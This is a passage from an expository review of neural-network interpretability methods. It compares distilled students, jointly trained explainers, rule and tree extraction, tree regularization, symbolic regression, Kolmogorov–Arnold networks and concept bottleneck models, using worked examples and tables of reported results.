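Babiker and colleagues tested the word scores by masking words in order of importance and measuring how fast the prediction changed. If the scores identify the important words, masking the top few should change many predictions. Using students from three of the six kinds of network, they compared their scores with a random order and with LIME, which was fitted to about 5,000 altered texts. Masking words by their scores changed the predictions faster than masking by LIME's scores.

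They also took the ten highest-scoring words in each of 1,000 film reviews and counted how many appeared in a published list of sentiment words. Their method found 597 positive and 382 negative words, compared with 423 and 353 for LIME and 286 and 236 for random choice.

In the masking tests, LIME and the word scores were both explaining the student. The student's prediction is a sum over words, so scores taken almost directly from that sum should beat LIME's estimate, which is based on altered texts. The result supports using the student's own formula to explain its predictions. It provides no evidence about the black box, because the tests didn't involve the black box's predictions.

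### What does a student that beats its teacher explain?

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would make the same mistakes, so it could not be more accurate than the teacher. Stanton and colleagues make this point about distillation in general. In DISK-CSV, the jointly trained transformer classifies 77.9% of the film reviews correctly and the student 81.9%, so they disagree on at least 4% of the 25,000 test reviews, or about 1,000, and possibly on as many as 40%. Babiker and colleagues don't report how often the two models agree.

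Stanton and colleagues measured how often a student network gives the same answer as its teacher. Agreement was surprisingly low, even when the student had the same architecture as the teacher and trained only on the teacher's outputs. On IMDB, the two had similar accuracy, 79.4% for the teacher and 80.4% for the student, but they agreed on only 86.5% of the reviews. Since there are only two classes, about 7.3% of all reviews were ones the student got right and the teacher got wrong, and about 6.3% were the reverse.

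Stanton and colleagues also found this with images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a student with the teacher's architecture was more accurate than the teacher. Given more images to learn from, the student matched the teacher more closely and its accuracy fell. On handwritten digits, however, a small network given enough examples agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time. When the teacher was a group of networks, much more accurate than any single one, copying it more closely generally made the student more accurate. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the difficulty of the optimization, since the students often failed to match their teachers even on the training data.

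A distilled language model can also gain accuracy from its teacher without reasoning the same way. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the average scores of the smallest models by up to 10%. But on four of the six math tasks, agreement with the teacher had no clear relation to accuracy, and on the other two, the more accurate students agreed with the teacher less. The overlap between the student's written reasoning and the teacher's was also nearly unrelated to accuracy. The students still depended on the teacher's outputs. When the researchers added heavy noise to the teacher's logits, one student's math score fell from 56% to 6%.

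The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that agree with a model on a sample of inputs from those that must give the same answer on every input in some domain. A student that scores higher than its teacher on a test set fails the stricter requirement on that set, because it must have answered some of the inputs differently.

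The disagreement may not matter much to a user who has both DISK-CSV models. The student is more accurate in these tests, runs about twelve times as fast as the transformer, and has a formula simple enough to check by hand, so it makes sense to use the student and drop the black box, as Rudin recommends. The black box is then at most a training aid. But where the black box is clearly the better model, as with a pretrained language model, the user will want to keep it, so the lack of agreement figures matters a great deal.

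### Explainers that use the hidden layers

An explainer can stay closer to the black box by taking its hidden states as input. *InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017) does this with a bird classifier. A second network receives all the classifier's layers joined into one list, r = [f₁, f₂, f₃], where f₁ is the input, f₂ the hidden layer and f₃ the class probabilities. It uses this list to write a sentence such as "this bird has wings that are brown and has a white belly".

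Barratt trained InterpNET's classifier until it stopped improving and then trained the sentence writer, so this isn't joint training in the full sense. He blocked the gradient at r so that training the sentence writer couldn't change the classifier. This procedure was the simplest he tried and worked best.

When the classifier had two hidden layers, the sentences scored 37.9 on METEOR, which measures how well a text matches reference texts written by people. The best earlier system scored 29.2. However, a version that received only the class probabilities scored 35.0. Barratt suggests that this version memorized the best description for each species. A model given the species can describe such birds without any information about how the classifier recognized a particular bird.

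The training target has the same weakness. People wrote the reference sentences to describe the birds, without knowing anything about the classifier. If the classifier recognized gulls by the sea behind them, the model that writes the explanations would still get a better score for mentioning white feathers.

FLINT trains the explainer and the classifier together. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, pair an image classifier f with an interpreter g. A small network turns some of f's late hidden layers into 24 to 36 numbers called attributes, and a linear layer predicts the class from them:

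g(x) = softmax(Wᵀ·Φ(x))

Φ(x) is the list of attributes and W holds their weights for each class. An attribute's contribution to a class is its value times its weight. Dividing this contribution by the largest one gives the attribute's relevance, so contributions of 4, 2 and −1 become relevances of 1, 0.5 and −0.25. The attributes start without names, and people work out what each one detects from the images that activate it most and from versions of those images altered to activate it even more.

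The loss again has four parts:

L = L_pred + β·L_out + γ·L_in + δ·L_cd

L_pred is the classifier's ordinary loss. L_out penalizes the interpreter when its class probabilities differ from the classifier's, which DISK-CSV never does directly. L_in requires a decoder to rebuild the image from the attributes. Without it, the attributes still predicted the class, but most of them showed no consistent visual pattern. L_cd favors a few active attributes for each image and a variety across many images. This keeps explanations short and discourages the interpreter from using one attribute per class, which would only repeat the prediction. Using all the terms from the start often made training fail, so Parekh and colleagues begin with L_pred and L_in, then add L_out in the third pass through the data and L_cd in the fourth.

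They also fitted the same interpreter to finished classifiers, which makes it possible to see what training the two together adds. Fidelity here is the percentage of images on which f and g choose the same class:

| Data set | Accuracy of f, trained alone | Accuracy of f, trained with g | Accuracy of g | Fidelity, trained together | Fidelity, g fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
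| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Joint training barely reduced accuracy, but it also barely improved fidelity. The only clear improvement was on CIFAR-10, and that comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers had to halve β for the version fitted after training. LIME, which had no access to the hidden layers, reached only 31.5% fidelity on CIFAR-10. FLINT's advantage over LIME seems to come mostly from its access to those layers, and little from joint training.

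In a survey with 20 people, 77.5% of responses agreed with the researchers' descriptions of what the attributes detected, and 83.7% rejected deliberately wrong descriptions. So people could make sense of the attributes, at least on sketches, but this doesn't show that the classifier relies on them. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete faithfulness, because f and g share hidden layers but compute their outputs separately. They suggest that anyone who needs such a guarantee should let g make the decisions, which would lower accuracy by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and nearly four points on FashionMNIST.

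Their later system, VisCoIN, follows this suggestion. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) freeze a trained classifier, build an interpreter on its hidden layers and use the interpreter as the predictor. On photographs of 200 bird species, the interpreter got 79.4% right, compared with 80.6% for the original classifier and 77.2% for FLINT's interpreter. A pretrained image generator converts the attributes back into pictures, so a person can increase one attribute and see what changes.

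The generator also allows a new test, in which the researchers set an image's most relevant attributes to zero, rebuilt the image and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On birds, the typical drop was 0.25 for VisCoIN and 0.004 for FLINT. Even removing VisCoIN attributes at random caused a larger drop than FLINT's, at 0.03. FLINT did much better on faces, with a drop of 0.25. Its poor result on birds may partly reflect its decoder, which produces much less realistic images, but it also suggests that attributes with high fidelity can carry little of the information the prediction needs.

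### Letting the explainer reshape the network

More recent work shows when joint training makes a large difference. Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, trained a neural network together with a linear surrogate that takes only the original inputs. The network has two losses, its prediction error and the squared difference between its output and the surrogate's. At each step, the method chooses the mix of the two gradients that gives the shortest combined vector:

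minimize ‖α·∇L_pred + (1 − α)·∇L_fid‖² over α from 0 to 1

Suppose the gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The shortest mix is (0.4, 0.8), at α = 0.2, and a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the shortest mix is zero, and no small step can lower one loss without raising the other.

On the Adult data set, where the task is to predict people's income, the mean squared difference between the network and the surrogate fell from 0.08 to 0.000012, while the network's F1 score fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. F1 dropped more on other data sets. On MAGIC, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, about halfway to the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model.

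Charalampakos and colleagues also trained both models at the same time, but each only on its own loss. The difference on Adult was 0.09, no better than fitting the surrogate afterwards, so the improvement came from letting the surrogate's error change the network, not from simultaneous training itself. This may also explain why FLINT gained so little. Its interpreter is flexible and has access to the hidden layers, so it can match the classifier without the classifier changing much, whereas a linear surrogate can match a network only if the network becomes more nearly linear.

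A match this close again raises the question of why anyone would keep the network. If the outputs are probabilities, a squared difference of 0.000012 means a typical gap of about 0.003. The two models should then almost always choose the same class, unless the network's outputs cluster near the cutoff, and the surrogate could make the decisions itself. Charalampakos and colleagues don't report the surrogate's accuracy, which would settle whether it could replace the network.

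Other recent systems also let the explanation shape the predictor. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) introduces ALIGN, in which one network learns to produce masks marking the important regions of an image, and a classifier learns to base its predictions on those regions. The classifier trains alone at first, so that poor early masks don't mislead it, and then the two networks take turns training. Sharing layers can also force a compromise between prediction and explanation. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that stopping its detector's training early favored detection, while training longer favored the explanations.

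Many of these explainers still learn from fixed examples of good explanations, as InterpNET did. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trains a filter to classify prompts as safe or unsafe and to mark the words responsible. The filter scores higher than LIME and SHAP at marking these words, but the score measures agreement with labeled words, and only the filter was trained on such labels.

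*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trains a language model to explain its decisions. It rewards the model for mentioning the factors that influenced a decision and leaving out those that didn't. A factor's influence is judged by how the decision changes when that factor is altered. Nobody can write the correct explanations in advance, because they change as the model learns, so the model has to be tested repeatedly during training.

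## How can training keep a network close to a small decision tree or a formula?

Charalampakos and colleagues found that a linear surrogate can match a network almost exactly if the network is trained partly on the surrogate's errors. The same approach works with a decision tree, which can express rules that a linear model can't, such as one that applies only to patients over 60. A person can follow a small tree one question at a time. In science, the readable form may instead be a short formula.

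### Putting rules in and taking them out

Researchers were already preparing networks to be readable in the early 1990s. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik built a network from rules written by experts, which could be incomplete or partly wrong. The rule "A if B and C" becomes a unit for A, with heavy links from the units for B and C and a threshold that only the two together can exceed. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Light links from other units let training add conditions the experts missed.

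After training, Towell and Shavlik turned each unit back into a rule. In their example, a unit has links with weights of about 6.1 from inputs A, C and F, links with weights of about 1.1 from four other inputs, and a threshold of 10.9. Each input is either 0 or 1. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two heavy links alone give 12.2, which is above it. The light links never change the result, so the unit computes "at least 2 of A, C and F".

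Weights rarely form such neat groups by themselves, so the method replaces similar weights with their average, deletes the groups that make no difference, and retrains the thresholds. Earlier methods searched for every combination of links that could switch a unit on, and the number of combinations grows very fast. Towell and Shavlik (1993) had to limit this search in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, and it still produced about 300 rules per task.

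Those tasks were to recognize two kinds of site in DNA. The experts' rules classified only 50% and 61% of the examples correctly. On new examples, the extracted rules were at least as accurate as the trained networks, perhaps because simplifying the networks removed some overfitting. One of the networks had about 3,000 links, and its rules fit in a small table. That network had learned to ignore many of the experts' rules. A different program, which edits rules directly, dropped the same ones, so the data probably didn't support them.

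The extracted rules can classify new examples without the network. They don't describe the original network exactly, because averaging the weights and retraining the thresholds changed it. The method relies on each unit keeping its meaning during training, and Towell and Shavlik say it is limited to networks built from rules.

### Trees fitted to finished networks

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program intended to work on any network. It fits a decision tree to the trained network's answers. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, since six even splits leave only about 16 of 1,000 examples on each branch. TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on a branch and use the network to label them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split.

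TREPAN extends the tree where the most disagreement with the network remains. It multiplies the share of inputs that reach a branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 40% of the inputs and 90% agreement scores 0.04. A branch with 10% of the inputs and 50% agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. The table compares the resulting trees with trees trained directly on the data, in percent of test examples:

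| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of ordinary tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoter sites in DNA | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on all four tasks, and on the protein-coding DNA task they averaged 10 forks instead of 155. However, a TREPAN fork can combine several conditions, as in "at least 2 of these 3". The networks were also small, with at most 40 hidden units. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 forks and warned that describing some networks closely might take very large trees.

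A small tree may match a network poorly partly because of the shape of its boundaries. A standard tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, so with two inputs its boundary between classes consists of horizontal and vertical lines. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and a network follows a simple rule, outputting "yes" when x₂ is greater than x₁. The network's boundary is a diagonal, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase. A tree that cuts the square into k vertical strips, with the best threshold in each, disagrees with the network on 1/(4k) of the square. With 4 strips, it needs 7 forks and is wrong on 6.25% of the square. To reduce that to 1%, it needs 25 strips and 49 forks.

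Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, avoid the staircase by letting each fork use all the inputs at once:

p = σ(β·(w·x + b))

Here p is the probability that an input goes right, σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) from the spam example, and w holds one learned weight for each input. A larger β makes the choice sharper. With w = (1, −1), a single fork can represent the diagonal. Each leaf holds a fixed list of class probabilities. The researchers choose the size of the tree in advance and train all the forks together by gradient descent, with a penalty that discourages forks from sending nearly all inputs the same way.

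A soft tree of depth 8 classified 94.45% of handwritten digits correctly when trained on the correct labels alone. Training it also on the probabilities given by a network that scored 99.21% raised its accuracy to 96.76%, so distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network. On a data set of letters, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, which closed only about a sixth of the gap to the teacher, a group of networks that scored 95.9%.

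Frosst and Hinton intend the tree to replace the network. The tree predicts from the single most probable leaf, because averaging over all the leaves is only slightly more accurate and would bring every fork into the explanation. Even so, the path for one digit passes through eight forks, each with a weight for every pixel. People can view each fork's weights as a picture, and some of these make sense. In a smaller tree, one fork separates 3s from 8s by whether the image contains the two strokes that would close the 3. Such pictures would be less helpful for data that don't form an image.

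Finding a good tree is also a hard search problem. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that uses a network's inner structure as well as its answers to find a tree in polynomial time, which is faster than the best known methods that learn from data or answers alone. But a small, accurate tree may not exist for a given network, since ordinary training doesn't encourage one.

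### Tree regularization

*Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) adds a penalty during training that favors, among equally accurate networks, the ones a small decision tree can imitate.

To calculate the penalty, they run the network on the training inputs and turn its outputs into yes-or-no predictions. They fit a decision tree to these predictions, not to the correct labels, and usually prune branches that don't help on held-out data. Then they count how many forks each input passes on its way to a leaf and take the average. Suppose that 50 of 100 inputs reach a leaf after one fork, 25 after two and 25 after three. The average path length is

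(50 × 1 + 25 × 2 + 25 × 3) / 100 = 1.75

This is the number of questions a person would have to answer for a typical input. Wu and colleagues preferred it to the total number of forks, which would count heavily against a tree that handles most cases quickly but needs a long branch for a few unusual ones. The full loss is

L = prediction loss + λ·Ω(W)

where W stands for all the network's weights, Ω(W) is the average path length and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

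Gradient descent can't use Ω directly. A tiny change in one weight usually leaves every yes-or-no prediction the same, so the fitted tree and its path length don't change, and the gradient is zero. When a prediction does flip, the program may build a different tree, and the path length can jump from 1.75 to 2.1. Neither case gives a direction for adjusting the weights.

Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the path length. It takes all of the main network's weights as input and outputs a single number, Ω̂(W). It learns from pairs of weights and true path lengths collected while the main network trains, by minimizing the squared error (Ω − Ω̂)² plus a small penalty on its own weights. Because Ω̂ is a smooth function, the researchers can compute its gradient, which shows how each of the main network's weights affects the estimate. They use this gradient to train the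 main network, and they refit the estimator from time to time.

The estimator is hard to train because it has many weights and few examples. In the sepsis experiment below, the largest network has 41,400 weights, so an estimator with 25 hidden units needs about a million weights of its own. It learns from only about 100 recent settings of the main network's weights, plus some extra examples that the researchers got by measuring path lengths for random weights and for networks trained without the penalty. They discarded old examples, which no longer resembled the current network.

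The first test of tree regularization used points in a square, where the correct boundary between the two classes was a parabola. The network trained on 350 points, with some labels near the boundary deliberately wrong, and was large enough to memorize those errors. The test also included two standard penalties for comparison, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (based on their squares). Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the boundary into a nearly straight line that misclassified many points. Strong tree regularization produced a few horizontal and vertical segments that roughly followed the parabola, and it predicted better than L1 or L2 at path lengths below 5.

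In another artificial test, the researchers knew the rule behind the labels. The answer was "yes" when the first input was on and a hidden process was in its first state. From a strongly regularized network they obtained a tree equivalent to the formula

yes = (x₀ = 1) and (x₃ = 1) and (x₄ = 0)

The last two conditions are a good way to recognize the hidden state from the inputs. In a stability test on the same data, seven of ten networks with different random starting weights led to trees with the same structure, and the other three trees were similar. With a very weak penalty, the trees varied widely.

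### Results for sepsis and HIV

The medical data included hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and records of 53,236 people with HIV. Wu and colleagues trained a GRU, a network that processes a record one time step at a time, to predict several outcomes together. The table gives some of their results as AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Path lengths are totals over the outcomes.

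| Model | Sepsis: death in hospital | Sepsis: ventilation | Sepsis: path length | HIV: death | HIV: therapy success | HIV: path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.82 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 39 |
| Standalone tree | 0.70 | 0.85 | 76 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 62 |
| GRU, 5 units, no penalty | 0.74 | 0.88 | 45 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 58 |
| GRU, 100 units, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.88 | 94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 67 |
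| GRU, 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 61 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 69 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 48 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 50 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 26 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 24 |

On the sepsis task, a moderate penalty shortened the paths by about a third without lowering AUC. Wu and colleagues report AUC gains over L1 and L2 at the same short path lengths of 0.05 to 0.1 on sepsis and 0.03 to 0.15 on predicting low immune-cell counts in HIV patients.

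The table also suggests a simpler option that they don't discuss, which is to train a smaller GRU without the penalty. On sepsis, a GRU with 5 hidden units and no penalty had shorter paths and a higher AUC than the large one at λ = 2,000, the strength they used for the trees they showed to a doctor. At λ = 5,000, the large GRU did clearly worse than logistic regression, which people can read directly. The sepsis test set had only 294 patients, so small differences mean little, but the gaps for ventilation are large. The penalty looks more useful on HIV, where the small GRU predicted deaths poorly, while the large one at λ = 5,000 roughly matched the standalone tree and had much shorter paths.

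That last comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the AUC in those rows is the network's. The tree that people read only approximates the network, and Wu and colleagues don't report the tree's own accuracy. For sepsis, the tree agreed with the network on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the outcome, and for HIV on 84% to 93%. These figures need a baseline, because if a network predicts that 85% of patients will survive, a tree with no forks that always predicts "survives" will agree with it 85% of the time.

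The trees were still useful for finding doubtful predictions. A sepsis specialist thought it sensible that the ventilation tree relied on measures of breathing. But the tree for deaths in hospital predicted a high risk for some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk for some with organ failure. This led to hypotheses about missing variables that might have affected the training. A ranking of inputs by importance would not have shown these combinations.

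Wu and colleagues also combined the network, a GRU, with a hidden Markov model, which is simpler and already fairly readable. The Markov model sorts the hours of a patient's record into a small number of states, and the GRU corrects its errors, so the tree has to describe only the corrections. For ventilation, this hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 with a path length of 28, compared with a path length of 60 for a GRU with the same number of states. The readable parts are the Markov model, which helps make the prediction, and the tree, which approximates the GRU's corrections.

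### Separate trees for separate regions

A single tree may be too small to describe a network in every situation. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, divided the inputs into regions and fitted a tree to the network's predictions in each. Doctors suggested grouping the sepsis patients by the severity of their organ failure or by the type of intensive-care unit. The penalty is the average path length in the most complicated region:

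Ω = max(Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ω_R)

Penalizing the maximum path length across regions, rather than the sum, prevents training from lowering the penalty by shortening a tree that is already simple. Suppose the path lengths in two regions are 1 and 6. With a sum, shortening the first tree from 1 to 0 would lower the penalty as much as shortening the second from 6 to 5, even though a tree with path length 0 gives everyone in its region the same answer. With the maximum, only the second change lowers the penalty.

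On an artificial problem with five regions, this version classified 93.1% of the test points correctly, with an average path length of 8.2. Regularization with a single tree got 84.5% with a path length of 6.3, and L2 regularization got 85.5% with a path length of 16.1. The regional method had an advantage because the researchers gave it the locations of the regions. On six real data sets, the trees agreed with the network on 88% to 91% of examples, and among networks with short paths, the regional ones generally predicted best.

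These results also show how much readability users give up for the network's extra accuracy. Wu and colleagues consider perfect agreement between the network and its trees undesirable, because the network could then do nothing that the trees couldn't. With a very strong penalty, their networks performed about as well as trees trained directly on each region, so a user might as well choose those trees. The penalty is most useful at moderate strengths, where the network handles some difficult cases better than its trees, but the trees may explain those cases wrongly.

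### Running time and a cheaper penalty

Fitting trees and training the estimator takes time. In the 2017 experiments by Wu and colleagues, one pass through a set of speech recordings took 3,977 seconds with tree regularization and 2,117 with L2. A pass through the sepsis data took 2,015 seconds with tree regularization and 822 without it. Refitting the estimator once every 25 passes would reduce the average for speech to about 2,191 seconds.

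The later sepsis experiments ran much faster. A training pass took 2.4 seconds with L2, 5.9 with one tree and 6.6 with regional trees. But each refit added about 21 seconds for a single tree and 40 for five regions, as long as several passes of ordinary training. The regional estimators also needed frequent refitting and low learning rates. The tree-fitting program had to run with its randomness switched off, because otherwise the same network could give different path lengths.

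Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, do without the estimator. Their penalty depends directly on the weights:

Ω = λ₁·Σ‖W‖₁ + λ₂·Σ‖WᵀW − I‖₁

The sums run over the layers. W is a layer's weight matrix, with one column per unit, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries, and I is the identity matrix. The L1 term favors units that use few inputs, so their boundaries run parallel to the axes, like a tree's. The orthogonality term penalizes units that use the same inputs in the same way.

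Three small layers show why the method needs both terms. Each has two inputs and two units:

| Weights of the two units | L1 term | Orthogonality term |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2.8 | 0 |

Only the layer in the top row does well on both. In the middle row, both units copy the same input and ignore the other. In the bottom row, both units mix the inputs, so a tree would have to approximate diagonal boundaries. This reasoning applies most directly to the first layer. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so the penalty encourages a tree-like network but doesn't measure whether a small tree fits it.

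Training on the parabola took 43 seconds with this penalty and 2,842 seconds with tree regularization. On two small real data sets, tree regularization took 30 and 73 times as long. Schaaf and colleagues got tree regularization to work on only three of their eight data sets, and they suspect that too many things can go wrong when two linked networks are trained. Wu and colleagues report a much smaller increase in training time, possibly because their main networks already took longer to train, so the estimator added proportionally less.

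On the parabola, though, only tree regularization gave both short paths and accurate predictions. The penalty that needs less computation did well on the seven real data sets. On hospital readmissions, it raised the agreement between tree and network from 81% to 92%. On several other data sets, ordinary networks already agreed with their trees on 93% or more of examples, and the main benefit was a shorter tree.

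A very short tree can also be uninformative. On a data set of mushrooms, one network's tree tested only whether a mushroom had no odor. Its average path length was 1, but it showed almost nothing about how the network combined features. A tree with a path length of 6.1 was more useful. Short trees weren't always stable. On the Titanic data, where the task is to predict which passengers survived, the trees from ten networks retrained with a strong penalty all gave the same prediction for only 70% of the test passengers. With weaker penalties, the trees gave the same prediction for every test passenger.

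All of these trees test the original inputs, so people can understand them only if those inputs are meaningful. A test on one pixel of a photograph explains very little. In a survey of models that combine networks and trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) say that typical trees are no longer expressive enough to approximate deep networks. Some newer models give a tree features from a network's hidden layers. This can improve accuracy, but people can then understand the tree only if they know what those features mean.

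### From messages to equations

For physical systems, an equation is often the natural readable form. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict how particles move. For each pair of particles, a small network computes a "message", which is a list of numbers. The model adds up the messages sent to each particle, and another network uses the total to predict that particle's acceleration. An L1 penalty during training pushes most of the numbers in the messages toward zero, so the few that remain have to contain the information about the forces.

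The researchers then applied symbolic regression, a search through many possible formulas for one that is both short and accurate. The penalty makes this search much easier, because it has to explain only a few numbers, each of which depends on one pair of particles. In a simulation of particles connected by springs, the search recovered a formula of essentially this form for part of a message:

m = (1 − 1/r)·(a·Δx + b·Δy)

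Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles, r is the straight-line distance, and a and b are constants. The formula is the law for a spring with a natural length of 1, so the message is zero at r = 1 and grows as the spring stretches. The constants a and b appear because the network can represent the force along a tilted axis.

The formula starts as an approximation of the small network that computes the messages. Researchers can then replace that network with the formula and refit its constants to the original data. After that, the formula's accuracy no longer depends on how well it matched the network.

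### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, has a structure that makes formulas easier to extract. An ordinary network multiplies numbers by learned weights and applies the same fixed function in every unit. A KAN instead learns a separate curve for each connection and adds up the results. Gao and colleagues give the basic form for n inputs:

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

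Here p runs over the n inputs and q from 1 to 2n + 1. Every φ and Φ is a function of one number, so a person can plot it as an ordinary curve. Multiplication shows how such curves can represent a formula that combines inputs:

x₁·x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The inner curves are straight lines that give the sum and the difference of the inputs. The outer curves are two parabolas, one of them upside down. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the result is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Two inputs allow five outer terms, and the other three are zero, so pruning can remove them.

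After training, researchers prune connections that contribute little and use symbolic regression to replace the remaining curves with familiar functions, such as squares or sines. Gao and colleagues say that this produces a concise formula in some cases. Before the curves are replaced, they are the network's own computation, so they pass the critical-path test without a surrogate. The formula replaces the network and may give slightly different answers, since learned curves rarely match familiar functions exactly.

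A large KAN can be hard to understand even if each curve is readable, because it has thousands of curves and its later layers apply theirs to sums that may have no simple meaning. Gao and colleagues cite Hou and others (2025), who found that KANs often need much more computation than ordinary networks, train less stably, and predict less well as the model or the number of inputs grows.

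## How are human concepts built into a hidden layer?

For inputs such as pixels, researchers can train a hidden layer to hold quantities that already have names, such as the color of a bird's wing. Concept bottleneck models use this approach. Earlier models that predicted through named attributes became less popular when ordinary networks became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks.

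### Two predictors and two losses

The model has two parts. A concept predictor g turns the input x into a list of concept scores, and a label predictor f turns those scores into the answer. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, then add a loss that pulls each unit toward its concept's label:

L = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ·Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

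Here y is the correct answer, cⱼ is the correct value of concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as the answer, but new inputs don't.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and separately trains f on the true concept values. *Sequential* training fits g first, then trains f on g's scores. *Joint* training minimizes the whole loss, so errors in the answer also change the concept scores. Joint training approaches sequential training when λ is very large and produces an ordinary network when λ is near zero.

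They tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other was to identify 200 species in CUB, a set of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The knee columns give root-mean-square errors, roughly the typical size of a mistake:

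| Training | Knees: grade | Knees: concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept scores, so its concept errors are measured with linear probes. On the knee task, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two training methods.

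The bottleneck also reduced errors when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in many species, and so on many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting the attribute than for predicting the species.

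### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the answer depends only on the concept scores, a person can fix a wrong score and get a new answer without retraining. Take a label predictor that is a simple sum:

grade = 0.2 + 0.8 × narrowing + 0.6 × spurs

Suppose the model gives an X-ray a score of 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs. The grade is 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.2. If a radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that score to 0, the grade drops to 1.0.

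Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the true values from the data set. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The test is optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

How well corrections worked depended on how the model was trained. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model did best because its label predictor had learned from true values. The others had learned from predicted scores, which follow a different distribution. In a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, replacing the scores with the true values made the grade predictions slightly less accurate.

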